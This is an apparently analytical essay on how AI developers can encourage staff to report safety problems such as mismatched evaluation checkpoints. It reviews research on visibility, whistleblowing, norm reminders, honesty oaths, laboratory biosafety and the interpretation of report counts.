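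Their model covers generosity and greed. A safety report also affects what colleagues think of the engineer's loyalty and competence, and visibility would magnify those judgements in the same way. In the reporter's rule, r is the chance that colleagues see her speak up and S is their approval. As another illustration with arbitrary numbers, suppose S is the average of her colleagues' opinions, which range from +40 for those who think she cares about safety to −40 for those who think badly of her. The other terms are the same as in the example of a named report with little hope of change, so she reports only if the left side of the rule exceeds 25.

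| Colleagues who think she cares | S | Left side if half of them hear (r = 0.5) | Left side if all of them hear (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 27: report | 39: report |
| 65% | 12 | 21: silence | 27: report |
| 50% | 0 | 15: silence | 15: silence |
| 20% | −24 | 3: silence | −9: silence |

Greater visibility changes the engineer's decision only in the second row, where most colleagues approve but she would stay silent with half the audience. In the last row, it makes silence more attractive. A bigger audience may also include someone who would retaliate. If it raised q, the chance of retaliation, from 0.2 to 0.3, the right side would rise to 35 and the engineer in the second row would stay silent even with the full audience.

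### How much being seen usually matters

*Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 results from 117 papers, covering 788,164 people, on how an audience affects many kinds of good behaviour. The average correlation between being observable and behaving well was 0.141. If half of all participants helped and the two groups were the same size, that would mean 57% helped when others could see them and 43% when nobody could.

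Outside the laboratory the correlation was only 0.077, which would mean 54% against 46%. When peers were watching, the average effect was 0.154, not clearly larger than the 0.100 for studies with no real observer, such as those that showed participants a picture of eyes. The largest effect, 0.352, came from 12 studies in which someone's only role was to watch. In one, observers stood directly behind participants who were deciding how much to contribute to a group. A company could have someone watch its engineers this closely, but they would probably find it unbearable.

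The effect was larger when people interacted repeatedly (0.269) or when their behaviour could influence how others treated them later in the study (0.248). Colleagues meet both conditions, so we may expect a larger effect than average among them. But effects vary widely between settings. If they follow a bell curve with the estimated spread, being seen would make behaviour worse in about one setting in five. Bradley and colleagues cite two field experiments on charitable giving in Morocco as evidence that this can happen. *Green when seen?*, a later laboratory study of environmental conservation, found no support for an effect of being seen.

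About three-quarters of the 134 results concerned giving money. The rest included giving blood, volunteering and voting. None of these normally involves telling a colleague that they made a mistake.

Voting and giving also differ from reporting because other people can often notice when someone doesn't do them. Bénabou and Tirole describe research by Patricia Funk on Switzerland, which introduced postal voting to make voting easier, but neighbours could then no longer see who had gone to the polls. Overall turnout didn't rise, and in small communities it fell. Some people had presumably been voting partly to avoid looking like bad citizens. An engineer who ignores a mismatched version number doesn't run that risk, because nobody else can tell whether she noticed it.

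Publicity can therefore reward people who report, but it can't easily shame people who don't. It may also work less well as reporting becomes more common, because each additional report, whether from the same person or someone new, earns less recognition. A company could make silence more visible by asking everyone who opened a test log to sign a statement before the release saying whether they have an unresolved concern. An engineer who had seen the mismatch would then have to mention it or sign a false statement. But someone who didn't want to sign could avoid it by never opening a log.

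### Reporting a manager in front of the public

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested how an audience affects reporting. They brought 471 people to a laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some formed firms of one manager and two employees, and others played members of the public. Each firm began with team tasks, such as telling Klee's paintings from Kandinsky's, to build some loyalty among its members.

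Employees then did sums that earned money for themselves and for a fund they shared with their manager. The manager could double the fund by solving harder problems, or by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each of six members of the public. Half of the fund went to the employees, so they gained if the manager broke the law.

Each employee decided in advance whether to report the manager for breaking the law. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and the public didn't get its money back. Butler and colleagues varied three features. Some employees would receive $5 for reporting, a net gain of $2.50. Some knew that members of the public could send a whistleblower a smiling, neutral or frowning face, which didn't affect anyone's pay. Finally, in some sessions the public knew that law-breaking cost them money, while in others they knew only that managers could break the law.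 Employees always knew how much the public knew.

The table gives the share of employees who chose to report, with about 26 employees in each group on average.

| | No reward, no faces | Reward, no faces | No reward, faces | Reward and faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of the harm | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

The possibility of receiving faces reduced reporting by about 15 percentage points when the public didn't know about the harm and increased it by about 16 points when the public did, though both estimates are imprecise. The increase came entirely from employees who would also receive a reward. Without one, the prospect of approval had no detectable effect even when the public knew about the harm.

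Money usually helped, and it didn't make approval less effective. This doesn't fit well with the argument that payment spoils a good deed. Butler and colleagues suggest that people may take a reward as a sign that reporting is the right thing to do. People already know that giving blood is good, so a payment mainly makes them wonder about the donor's motives. They may be less sure what to think of someone who reports her manager. Payment did seem to displace another motive when the public knew about the harm but couldn't send faces. The reward had no effect in that case, and Butler and colleagues can only guess why.

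Overall, 63% of the public sent a smile and only 4% a frown, so employees seem to have worried about disapproval that hardly anyone expressed. The unaware public, whose judgement seemed to deter employees, was the more approving. When there was no reward, 72% of them sent smiles, compared with 39% of the aware public, though each of these two percentages comes from only 18 people. Butler and colleagues suggest that people who knew they had lost money may have blamed the whistleblower as a member of the firm, or just used the faces to show how they felt about the result.

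An engineer may make the same mistake about her colleagues. Her report also resembles the cases in which the public was unaware, because colleagues who hear that she delayed a release over a version number can't see what the untested model might have done. If the company wants them to know she made the report, it should first explain why the test mattered.

Having an audience may not affect everyone. The draft *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) reported that the chance of approval or disapproval influenced left-leaning participants but not right-leaning ones, and that a repeat of the experiment at a more conservative university confirmed this. The result deserves little weight because it isn't in the main text of the published paper.

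### Teammates, other teams and leaders

The faces in this experiment came from strangers. Butler and colleagues left out messages from co-workers to keep the design simple, but an engineer has to work with hers. Bergemann and Aven (2023) studied ties between co-workers in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, using a 2010 survey of US federal employees. They analysed responses from 2,901 people who had seen illegal or wasteful activity by another government employee in the past year. Of these, 54% had reported it to someone who could act, such as a supervisor.

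Whether respondents reported wrongdoing depended on who had done it and how cooperative their own team was. They rated how far "a spirit of cooperation and teamwork" existed in their work unit. When the wrongdoer belonged to their own unit, the estimated chance of a report fell from 61% in the least cooperative units to 48% in the most cooperative. When the wrongdoer worked elsewhere, it rose from 42% to 59%. Bergemann and Aven think that members of close teams protect each other, but also expect their teammates to support them if they report an outsider.

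People rated their team after deciding whether to report, so reporting might have damaged team relations, not the other way round. However, the pattern remained when Bergemann and Aven excluded people whose reports had led to unhappy colleagues or reprisals. They also asked 294 American workers in a vignette experiment to imagine either a close or a quarrelsome team, and the workers' intentions to report followed the same pattern. So did federal employees' answers about hypothetical wrongdoing, although the difference between the least and most cooperative units was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The percentages from real incidents may therefore exaggerate how much team spirit matters.

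This is good news for the engineer, because she doesn't belong to the evaluations team. If her own team is close, she could show them the log first and ask whether someone will back her up. The teammates of the evaluator who loaded the old checkpoint are the most likely to notice his mistake, but the better they get on with him, the less likely they may be to report it. They might fix it quietly, which would be fine if they did it before the release, but other teams wouldn't learn from the mistake.

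Hiding the reporter's name may not solve this problem. Bergemann and Aven found the same pattern when they excluded everyone whose employer had identified them as the source of a report. Anonymity can protect someone from her teammates' anger, but she may still not want to get a friend into trouble. A company can help more by making clear that nobody gets into trouble for an honest mistake.

Colleagues can also think less of people who speak up. *Leaders can avoid whistleblower penalty* (Guest, 2016) describes experiments in which David Mayer and colleagues at the University of Michigan exposed participants to unethical behaviour, such as cheating on a virtual team task. Participants saw ordinary members who objected as more hostile and unfriendly than those who said nothing. They judged leaders less harshly for objecting, and in one experiment thought more highly of them for it. Some of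 these leaders had a title but no authority over the participants.

Guest's article is a university press release that gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it can't show how much protection a job title offers. But the result suggests an easy way to help a junior engineer. A senior colleague who agrees with her could present her finding, as long as she gets credit if she wants it and can answer questions about the log. That colleague should not be the manager responsible for the release date, who might present the finding as a documentation issue.

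### When visibility makes work worse

Workers' concern about how others see them can also interfere with ordinary technical work. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers through Upwork to categorize images. Each worker chose an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation, and could then change the answer. The job paid $10, and a human resources specialist's ratings would help decide which 30% of workers could return for $20.

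The specialist would see how many of each worker's final answers were correct. For some workers, she would also see how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. Workers knew whether she would see this. They also knew that she was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI system, so they had no good reason to hide their use of it.

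Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when this was private and 26.2% when the specialist could see it, and their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Some workers learned that the specialist already knew about their good record on the platform, but this didn't help either.

Almog found that workers feared looking unsure of their own judgement. He let them choose a trait for the firm to praise in public feedback on their profiles. When the feedback would also reveal how much they had used the AI, the share who chose confidence in their judgement more than doubled. Their fear was reasonable, because some returning workers who rated others penalised them for relying on the AI, despite having a financial reason to pick the most accurate people. Accepting three extra AI recommendations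 lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting an answer wrong.

Taking advice from an AI system is different from reporting a safety problem, but both can require someone to admit that their first judgement was wrong. Suppose a developer showed managers how often each evaluator reruns a finished test or asks for a second opinion. Almog's results suggest that some evaluators would do these things less often, even if the developer told everyone that they are signs of careful work. The engineer might also hesitate to ask whether a version number looks odd if her question went into a record of how often she needs help.

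### Thanking people and counting reports

A developer that wants to use visibility to get more safety reports could thank staff publicly, share team report counts, publish a leader's own mistake or post an anonymous notice of a fix. None of the studies above tested whether any of these increases reporting, so the case for each is an inference.

The most obvious design is to publicly thank people who report problems, with their consent. The average effect of being seen is weak evidence for this. The experiment by Butler and colleagues supports it mainly where colleagues understand the harm and the reporter also receives something. A small bonus might therefore be worth trying, despite the evidence from blood donors. The bonus should not depend on how serious the problem turns out to be, since that would give engineers a reason to exaggerate.

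An engineer may not feel free to withhold consent when an executive wants to praise her. Bénabou and Tirole also argue that people may accept a reward they don't want because refusing it can look like another way of seeking admiration. Whoever runs the reporting channel should ask her privately, after the company has dealt with the problem, and treat silence as a refusal. If nearly everyone agrees to be named, colleagues will pay more attention to the one fix without a name, so the company should randomly leave out the names of some people who agreed.

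Staff could game public thanks by reporting trivial problems, or by holding back an important report until the week of the staff meeting. Holding back a report is worse, because the model might be released in the meantime. Managers could nominate their friends. Executives might thank only people whose reports were convenient, and staff would soon notice that nobody who delayed a launch was ever thanked. The company could occasionally thank someone whose concern was reasonable but turned out to be wrong, which would address the engineer's fear of holding up a release for nothing.

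Publishing the number of reports from each team names no one and draws on people's concern for their team's reputation, but Bergemann and Aven's results are a reason for caution. For example, a close-knit team might file 12 reports in a quarter, 10 of them about other teams, while another files five, all about its own mistakes. A ranking by number of reports would put the first team on top, although the second has been more open about its own work. Two teams could also both rise in the ranking by reporting each other's minor errors, or by splitting one problem into five tickets.

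If managers treat a high number of reports as a sign of sloppy work, teams will report less. A count of one in a team of five may also identify the reporter. It would be safer to publish a single total for the whole company, alongside the number of reports that led to a change. This would remove most of the competitive pressure between teams, but pressure to produce reports doesn't necessarily make people willing to mention a real problem.

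### Admitting mistakes and showing fixes

Leaders could publish their own errors. If the people staff most respect admit mistakes, admitting one becomes weaker evidence of carelessness, and the evaluator with the old checkpoint has less to fear from doing so. The experiments by Mayer and colleagues support this only indirectly, because they were about objecting to other people's conduct. They also suggest that audiences may judge leaders more kindly, in which case a junior evaluator can learn little from an executive's admission about how colleagues would react to his own.

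Leaders can easily game this design. An executive might describe a harmless mistake from ten years ago, or one that makes her look good, such as having trusted her team too much. Someone else should choose the example from the company's records of recent incidents. The account should include the mistake's consequences and how the company found out about it. An admission such as "I approved a release without checking which version we had tested" would be much more useful to an evaluator than a speech about humility.

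The company can also publicise fixes without naming the people who reported the problems. The experiment by Butler and colleagues supports this when colleagues can't easily see the harm, because the prospect of being judged reduced reporting in that case. Staff still learn that reports lead to changes, which matters more to an engineer who doubts that anyone will act than to one who wants public recognition. The drawback is that the reporter gets no public credit, though the person who handled her report can still thank her privately, and she knows she did the right thing.

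A company could fill such a notice with easy fixes and leave out the difficult ones, or announce a fix before completing it. It should therefore also list the problems it has decided not to fix and explain why, unless this would create a security risk. If the notice came out monthly and mixed problems from staff reports with those from random checks, its timing would not reveal who reported a problem. It could read: "We found two safety tests that used old checkpoints and reran both before release. One of the new results was worse, so we have restricted what the model can do."

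## Reminding staff of safety norms

A monthly notice of fixes is also a reminder, because staff who read it learn that colleagues report problems and may wonder whether they have one to report. A company could remind them more directly, with a poster, a line in the release checklist or an annual training course. These are all meant to raise norm salience by bringing a shared rule to mind when someone is deciding what to do. Reminders cost little and few people object to them, but the evidence that they work is mixed. Other laboratories repeated one of the most cited experiments in their favour and did not get the same result.

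### What people do and what they approve of

*Dictator Game Giving* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2014) separates two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what people usually do. An injunctive norm is what people think others ought to do, and they disapprove of anyone who doesn't. A formal rule differs from both, since a company can write one that nobody follows or cares about. At the engineer's company, a written policy might require staff to report any doubt about a safety test. Her colleagues might all agree that people should report their doubts, but in practice they might just mention them over lunch and go back to work.

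The psychologist Robert Cialdini argued that a norm guides people's conduct when they are paying attention to it. In an experiment that Raihani and McAuliffe describe, passers-by saw someone drop litter in a place already full of it. They were less likely to drop their own if somebody had swept the existing litter into a pile. Many people had littered in both cases, but the pile suggested that others disapproved, and seeing someone litter seems to have drawn attention to that disapproval.

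The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a social norm only if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that those others expect it of them. If she is right, reminding engineers of the rule won't achieve much when they think everyone else ignores it.

Bicchieri and Xiao tested this with the dictator game. They told some players that most others had given at least 40% of the money, or that most had given 20% or less. They told other players that most people thought a dictator should give these amounts. Players shared more fairly after hearing that fairness was common or expected than after hearing that selfishness was. When the two messages contradicted each other, it made no difference which one favoured fairness. However, players' own beliefs about what others would do predicted their choices, while their beliefs about what others expected did not. That supports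 only half of Bicchieri's condition, and even this half is uncertain, because generous people may assume that others are generous too.

### "Most of your colleagues report near misses"

An AI developer that wants more reports of near misses could tell staff, "Most of your colleagues report near misses," or, "Too few people report near misses." A worried safety manager would probably choose the second message because it sounds more urgent, but staff might also learn from it that not reporting is normal.

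Managers of a forest in the United States had a similar problem with visitors stealing petrified wood. Researchers put up signs reading "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park". Theft went up, even though other signs prohibited it.

Telling people that they are doing better than average can also make them do worse. In a study of 287 American households, researchers told people how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. Those who had used more than average cut back, but those who had used less began to use more. The increase disappeared when the researchers added a smiling or sad face to show approval or disapproval. A developer that tells each team how its reports compare with the company average could therefore discourage the teams that report most, unless it also makes clear that it wants them to continue.

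Krupka and Weber (2009), in *The focusing and informational effects of norms on pro-social behavior*, separated the effect of drawing attention to a norm from the effect of learning how many people follow it. Thinking about or observing other people's behaviour made participants more generous even when they expected or saw little generosity, and more generous still when they expected or saw more of it.

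The two effects can work in opposite directions, as the reporter's rule illustrates. The engineer reports if pB + m + rS > qC + e. In the earlier example of a named report with little hope of change, pB is 10, r is 0.5 and the right side is 25. Suppose either message raises m, the moral satisfaction of speaking up, from 5 to 12 because it gets her thinking about her duty. She learns something different about her colleagues from each message, so the approval she expects from them, S, also differs. The numbers are again arbitrary.

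| Message | m | S | Left side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −10 | 10 | Silence |
| "Most of your colleagues report near misses" | 12 | 10 | 27 | Report |
| "Too few people report near misses" | 12 | −20 | 12 | Silence |

Here the complaint about low reporting is slightly better than no message, as Krupka and Weber would predict, but much worse than the alternative. If the complaint raised m only to 8, the left side would be 8, and the company would have done better to send no message, as in the petrified forest.

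Some evidence supports the assumption that a message changes behaviour by changing beliefs. Goeschl et al. (2018), in *From social information to social norms*, varied what people learned about others' donations. This changed what they believed others gave, which in turn changed what they gave themselves.

The better message has to be true, though, and a developer can rarely know whether it is. The company can count the near misses that staff report but not the ones they keep to themselves, so it can't honestly claim that most people report the near misses they notice. It could instead give a fact it knows, such as "Staff reported 43 near misses last quarter, and we changed something after 30 of them." The engineer would then learn that other people report and that reports have a decent chance of success, which also raises p.

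### Telling staff what colleagues approve of

A company can find out what staff approve of more easily than what they do, because it can ask them. It is unclear whether telling staff what their colleagues approve of (an injunctive message) works better than telling them what their colleagues do (a descriptive message). Raihani and McAuliffe cite a study in which adolescents ate more fruit after learning how much their peers ate, but not after learning how much their peers thought they should eat. In another study, people said they would save more for retirement after hearing that an expert recommended it than after hearing that most employees did it.

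Raihani and McAuliffe asked roughly 1,200 online workers how much of a dollar they would give to a stranger. Some workers first read that most players gave at least a target amount, either 20 or 50 cents. Others read that the suggested gift was at least that amount. Two control groups read an irrelevant fact about the age of people on the website. The suggestion made people more likely to give at least the target amount, while the statement about most players had no clear effect.

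The two control groups should have behaved alike, but 48% of one and 38% of the other gave at least 50 cents. Raihani and McAuliffe compared the 50-cent messages with the less generous group, which makes those messages look more effective. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a plain suggestion can work, but poor evidence that suggestions generally work better than statements about what others do.

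People were also more likely to meet a smaller request. Among those who read a message about 20 cents, 69% gave at least 20 cents, while 56% of those who read a message about 50 cents gave at least 50. Asking for more still increased the average gift. A safety report differs from a donation because half a report may be all the company needs. If the engineer sends two lines saying that the version numbers don't match, somebody else can do the rest. A reminder that asks for two lines will probably persuade more people than one that asks for a full account of the risk.

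### The Ten Commandments experiment

Another approach is to remind people of morality in general. In a 2008 experiment, Mazar, Amir and Ariely asked 229 participants to write down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. Participants then searched grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten. Two people chosen at random would receive $10 for every grid they said they had solved. Half of the participants kept their answer sheets, so nobody could check what they claimed.

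When nobody could check, people who had recalled books claimed to have solved 4.22 matrices on average, and people who had recalled the Ten Commandments claimed 2.77. When the researchers counted the correct answers themselves, both groups averaged about 3.1. Recalling the Commandments therefore seemed to eliminate cheating.

The theory behind the experiment is that people cheat only as far as they can still think of themselves as honest, and that a moral reminder makes it harder to do both. The theory might also apply to staying silent about a safety concern. The engineer can tell herself that the evaluations team has probably rerun the test and still feel honest, but a reminder that morning might make her notice that she hasn't checked.

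In Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 25 laboratories in several countries repeated the experiment with 5,786 students, following a pre-published plan that the original researchers helped develop. The main analysis used the 19 laboratories that met its conditions, with 4,674 participants. Where cheating was possible, people who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more matrices than people who had recalled books, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seven of the 19 laboratories found a difference in the original direction, but none of the seven could rule out chance. Results varied between laboratories no more than chance would produce, and there was no sign that the reminder worked better where students were more religious.

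The replication is strong evidence against the original result, which policy advisers had used in recommendations to President Obama. It is weaker evidence about reminders in places where people often misbehave, because these students hardly cheated. Students who had recalled books claimed only about 0.15 more matrices when nobody could check, so even a reminder that stopped all cheating could have lowered the average claim by only about that much. The only clear sign of cheating came from students who had just been thinking about the Ten Commandments. They claimed 0.24 more matrices when nobody could check, though they did not cheat detectably more than the other group.

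### Promising to be honest

Oaths have worked better than asking people to recall a list of rules. They are more demanding, because a person promises to be honest about a particular task just before doing it. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 oaths that 44 researchers had proposed, evaluated and selected. The 21,506 participants, in Britain and the United States, played an online game in which they could gain money by evading tax. One further group took no oath.

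Ten of the 21 oaths increased tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no statistically significant effect. If none of the oaths worked, about one of the 21 would still look significant by chance, so ten significant results are good evidence that some oaths work, at least in this game and right after people take them.

The 44 specialists could not predict which oaths would work best, although they guessed better than ordinary people did. An AI developer's legal department probably can't predict the best wording for a safety statement either, so the company should try several versions instead of debating one.

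### Why speaking up is different

Most of these experiments measured whether people took money they weren't entitled to or shared money they could have kept. Nobody had to tell a superior that something was wrong. The participants also knew which choice was honest or generous. A player who evades tax in a game knows he is doing it, but the engineer doesn't know whether three weeks of further training matter. If she reads "raise safety concerns" on a poster, she may agree and still not think of the version number as a safety concern.

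The tax game is a better fit for the evaluator who loaded the old checkpoint. He knows something others don't, and he has to choose between admitting it and letting people believe the test was fine. Asking him to sign "The version I tested is the version we are releasing" would force him either to tell the truth or to lie in writing. If he loaded the wrong checkpoint by accident and hasn't noticed, his honesty hardly matters, but the statement could still help by prompting him to check the log before signing.

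An employee also has more to lose than a participant. A reminder may raise m, but it doesn't reduce the risk of retaliation. In the example with no message, the left side of the rule is 10 and the right side is 25, so m would have to rise from 5 to more than 20 before the engineer reported. A reminder is more likely to persuade someone who was already close to reporting, perhaps because she trusts her manager and had just been too busy to write the report.

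Timing is another difference. Students solved the matrices within minutes of recalling the Commandments, and people took the oaths before a single game. An employee who completes a safety course in January may notice a faulty test in September, and these experiments give no reason to think she will still have the course in mind. A one-line reminder on the page where the company approves a release would at least reach people at the right moment.

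### The same gap in laboratory biosafety

Like staff at AI developers, biologists who work with dangerous organisms are highly trained, want results quickly, and do work that outsiders can't easily see. According to Greene, Palmer and Relman in *Motivating Proactive Biorisk Management*, three surveys found that between 25% and 38% of laboratory researchers said they had experienced an accident and not reported it. These are shares of all the researchers surveyed, so the share of accidents that went unreported could be higher or lower.

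Laboratory safety training mostly teaches skills, such as how to follow a procedure, and rarely addresses what would motivate a busy scientist to use them. In annual surveys at an American conference, almost half of the safety staff and scientists named "competing priorities" as a barrier to better laboratory safety. This was the most common answer, followed by apathy. In another survey, one scientist wished it were possible to choose apathy three times. People with these attitudes already know the rules, so reminding them seems unlikely to help.

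Some training uses accounts of past disasters and near misses to make the risks feel real. Greene, Palmer and Relman knew of no study that had measured whether this changes what scientists believe or do. They suspect that some scientists conclude that disasters are rare or have nothing to do with their own work. Staff at an AI developer might react the same way to a film about a past catastrophe, so the developer would do better to use a mistake made by a nearby team.

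Greene, Relman and Palmer later surveyed 127 life scientists at one American university for *Unmet Expectations* (2025). The survey covered three risks: laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of materials, and publishing information that others could use to cause harm. They asked most participants how often they thought about one of these risks and how often a typical scientist in their field should. Only 17 of 84 people thought about it as often as they said a typical scientist should. This included 8 of 19 professors, compared with 9 of 65 students and other staff. Yet large majorities felt at least some unofficial responsibility to consider the risk, from 71% for accidents to 93% for publishing dangerous information.

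The groups were small, and people who care about safety may have been more willing to answer. The questions were also about considering risks, which is easier than reporting them. Still, a striking number of scientists fell short of a standard they had set themselves, and most of them already believed that safety mattered.

Greene, Relman and Palmer suggest that training should tell scientists what their colleagues believe. People often underestimate how many others share their private views, and learning the true number can change what they do. It matters which result is shared. "Most of your colleagues feel responsible for these risks" is encouraging and true of the people surveyed. The researchers also propose raising awareness that scientists may not consider risks as often as they would like. That message seems unwise because it resembles the sign in the petrified forest, which told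 visitors that many others had taken wood and appeared to increase theft.

An AI developer could easily try the encouraging version by asking its evaluators anonymously, "If your test had used the wrong version of a model, would you want someone from another team to tell you?" If 90% said yes, the company should tell everyone. The engineer's worry that the evaluations team will take offence would then look exaggerated, and she could mention the survey when she wrote to them. Some evaluators would say yes because it sounds good, so the true figure might be lower. If only half said yes, the company would have found a more serious problem than a lack of reminders.

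### When the boss ignores the rules

Greene and colleagues warn that a well-designed introduction to biosafety may have little effect in a laboratory whose head ignores the rules. New members learn the rule from the course, but they learn the descriptive norm, or what people actually do, from the person in charge of their careers.

*Drivers of bat researchers' intent to adopt field hygiene practices* examined what made people who handle bats intend to follow precautions such as wearing protective equipment. The best predictors were the norms they perceived and how able they felt to follow the precautions. What their mentors did and approved of made up a large part of those norms. The study measured intentions, and some researchers may not act on theirs, but it suggests that a reminder about masks should start with the mentors.

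Senior people can also stop a discussion of norms from working. Greene and colleagues describe a project in which social psychologists encouraged laboratories to agree on a formal policy for the order of authors' names on papers. In early trials, some laboratory heads pressured their staff, intentionally or not, to keep dissenting views to themselves, so the psychologists had junior members help lead the discussions. Four months later, they found large effects on how many people said their laboratory used a formal policy. Author order is a sensitive subject among scientists, so discussing it is closer to speaking up than solving a matrix puzzle is. However, the result relied on self-reports.

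A developer could copy the method in its safety training. A junior evaluator could present a real mistake from the past year and ask each team member what they would have done if they had noticed it. The team's manager would attend but speak last. The exercise would take an hour and would probably reveal more about the team's norms than safety posters would.

### Notices, training and commitments at AI developers

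Reminders are most useful when staff learn something from them. Some AI staff have said that they don't know how their employer's reporting system works, and asking about it can reveal that an employee is thinking of reporting. A notice to all staff solves both problems. Suppose the engineer knows only that she can tell her manager, who has a launch to deliver, so she puts p at 0.1. She then learns that a named person outside the launch team can postpone a release, and raises p to 0.3. The left side of the rule goes from 10 to 30, and she reports, though her sense of duty is no stronger.

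Staff could learn how to report a problem from the annual notice of rights that SB 53 requires, but only if they remember it when they need it. A short note in the evaluation logs would be easier to find. It might read: "If this version number doesn't match the release, message the release safety lead. Two lines are enough. She can postpone the launch and will reply within a day." An engineer who read this would know that the mismatch matters, whom to tell, how much to write and what will happen next. The company would have to make sure that the safety lead did reply within a day.

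Written safety commitments can also serve as reminders if they are specific. "We evaluate our models carefully before release" does little to help the engineer tell whether something is wrong, because a test on a three-week-old checkpoint may have been careful. If the company has promised to test the version it releases or explain publicly why it didn't, she can see the problem at once. She doesn't need to judge how dangerous the model is, and she can quote the promise to a manager who thinks she is fussing.

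A reminder can't do much when staff have seen leaders do the opposite. Suppose the engineer watched a colleague lose an interesting project after delaying a launch, and now puts the chance of retaliation at 0.4. The right side of the rule rises to 45. Even if she knows about the release safety lead, the left side is only 30, so she stays silent. Another email about speaking up will probably remind her of her colleague. She may also suspect the company wants a record of having told everyone to report, so that it can blame them if they don't.

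A reminder can still be useful after an event like that if it settles a practical question. The day after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, a message telling staff that the company welcomed safety concerns would have added little to what it was already saying in public. A list of what employees may discuss with METR, and on which messaging apps, would have been far more helpful to staff who talked to outside evaluators for their jobs.

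Leaders can also take part in training. Greene and colleagues quote biosafety specialists who found that directors show more commitment by attending a course with the staff than by sending a memo. This is an impression from experience, not the result of a trial, but attending takes an executive only an afternoon. She could use some of that time to describe the last release she postponed because of a report. If she can't think of one, the staff will notice, and she should probably find out why before sending another reminder.

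## How to tell whether reporting has improved

If an executive can't think of a release she postponed because of a report, her company may have few serious problems, or its staff may be keeping them to themselves. Counting reports won't tell her which. Suppose staff at an AI developer reported 8 faulty safety tests last year and 16 this year. If nobody reports the same problem twice, the count is the product of three quantities:

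reports = problems × share noticed × share of noticed problems reported

Any of the three could have doubled while the other two stayed the same.

| | Problems | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Reports | Problems nobody reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 40 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | 32 |
| This year, if tests got worse | 80 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 16 | 64 |
| This year, if staff notice more | 40 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 16 | 24 |
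| This year, if staff are more willing to report | 40 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 16 | 24 |

A fall in reports is as hard to interpret as a rise. If the count dropped to 4, the company might have fixed half its faulty tests, or half the people who would have reported one might now be too afraid to.

### The hospital units with more errors

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson, who expected hospital units with better leaders to have fewer drug errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. Detected error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly instead had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74.

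Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were probably more willing to report their mistakes. Errors found only through voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79, compared with 0.31 for errors that also appeared in a chart review. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

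With only eight units, the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance. A direct measure of willingness to report also fell short of the study's threshold for statistical significance. Edmondson acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. The study therefore gives good reason not to treat a high count as bad news, but it doesn't show that the better-led units were safer.

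Other researchers have read such counts the opposite way. In *The Safety Organizing Scale*, Vogus and Sutcliffe developed a questionnaire on safety culture and treated fewer reported errors as evidence that the behaviour it measured might make patients safer. That conclusion assumes that all units were equally willing to report errors, which Edmondson's results call into question.

### Hotline reports and lawsuits

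In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch describe how they compared internal report counts with outcomes outside the company, such as lawsuits and settlements. They had data from the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies, covering subjects such as harassment, theft, workplace safety and financial reporting. A company whose use of its system was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. They found no evidence that companies with more internal reports also had more reports to regulators.

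If a high count mainly meant that a company had more problems, companies with high counts should also have had more lawsuits. Stubben and Welch think that reports give managers a chance to deal with problems before anyone sues. But well-run companies might both encourage reporting and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The companies that used their reporting systems more were also older and more profitable. According to a passage from the study in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment*, companies with rapid growth, weak governance or weak internal controls used theirs less. An AI developer that doubles its staff in a year might therefore receive few reports for reasons that have little to do with its safety.

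NAVEX Global (2019), the reporting service that Anthropic uses, supplied the data and publicised the results. It had an obvious interest in the finding, though that doesn't make the finding wrong. To protect confidentiality, it withheld names and the text of the reports from the researchers, so they couldn't check how serious each report was. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the risks that matter most at an AI developer, because nobody sues over a dangerous model that the company hasn't released or a faulty test that nobody outside knows about.

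### Measures that are harder to misread

A more useful measure is the share of problems found without relying on reports that staff had already reported. Suppose the company checks a random sample of test logs and finds 12 mismatched version numbers, and its records show that staff had already reported five of them, or 42%. If this share rises from year to year, staff are noticing or reporting a larger share of problems, even if the number of faulty tests has changed. The same figure gives a rough estimate of how many problems exist. If staff reported 10 mismatches across all the logs, and that is 42% of the total, there were probably about 24.

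These estimates are rough because, with only 12 problems, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 72%. The checks also have to cover the kind of problem the company cares about. A program that compares version numbers can't detect that an evaluator felt pressured to call a bad result inconclusive.

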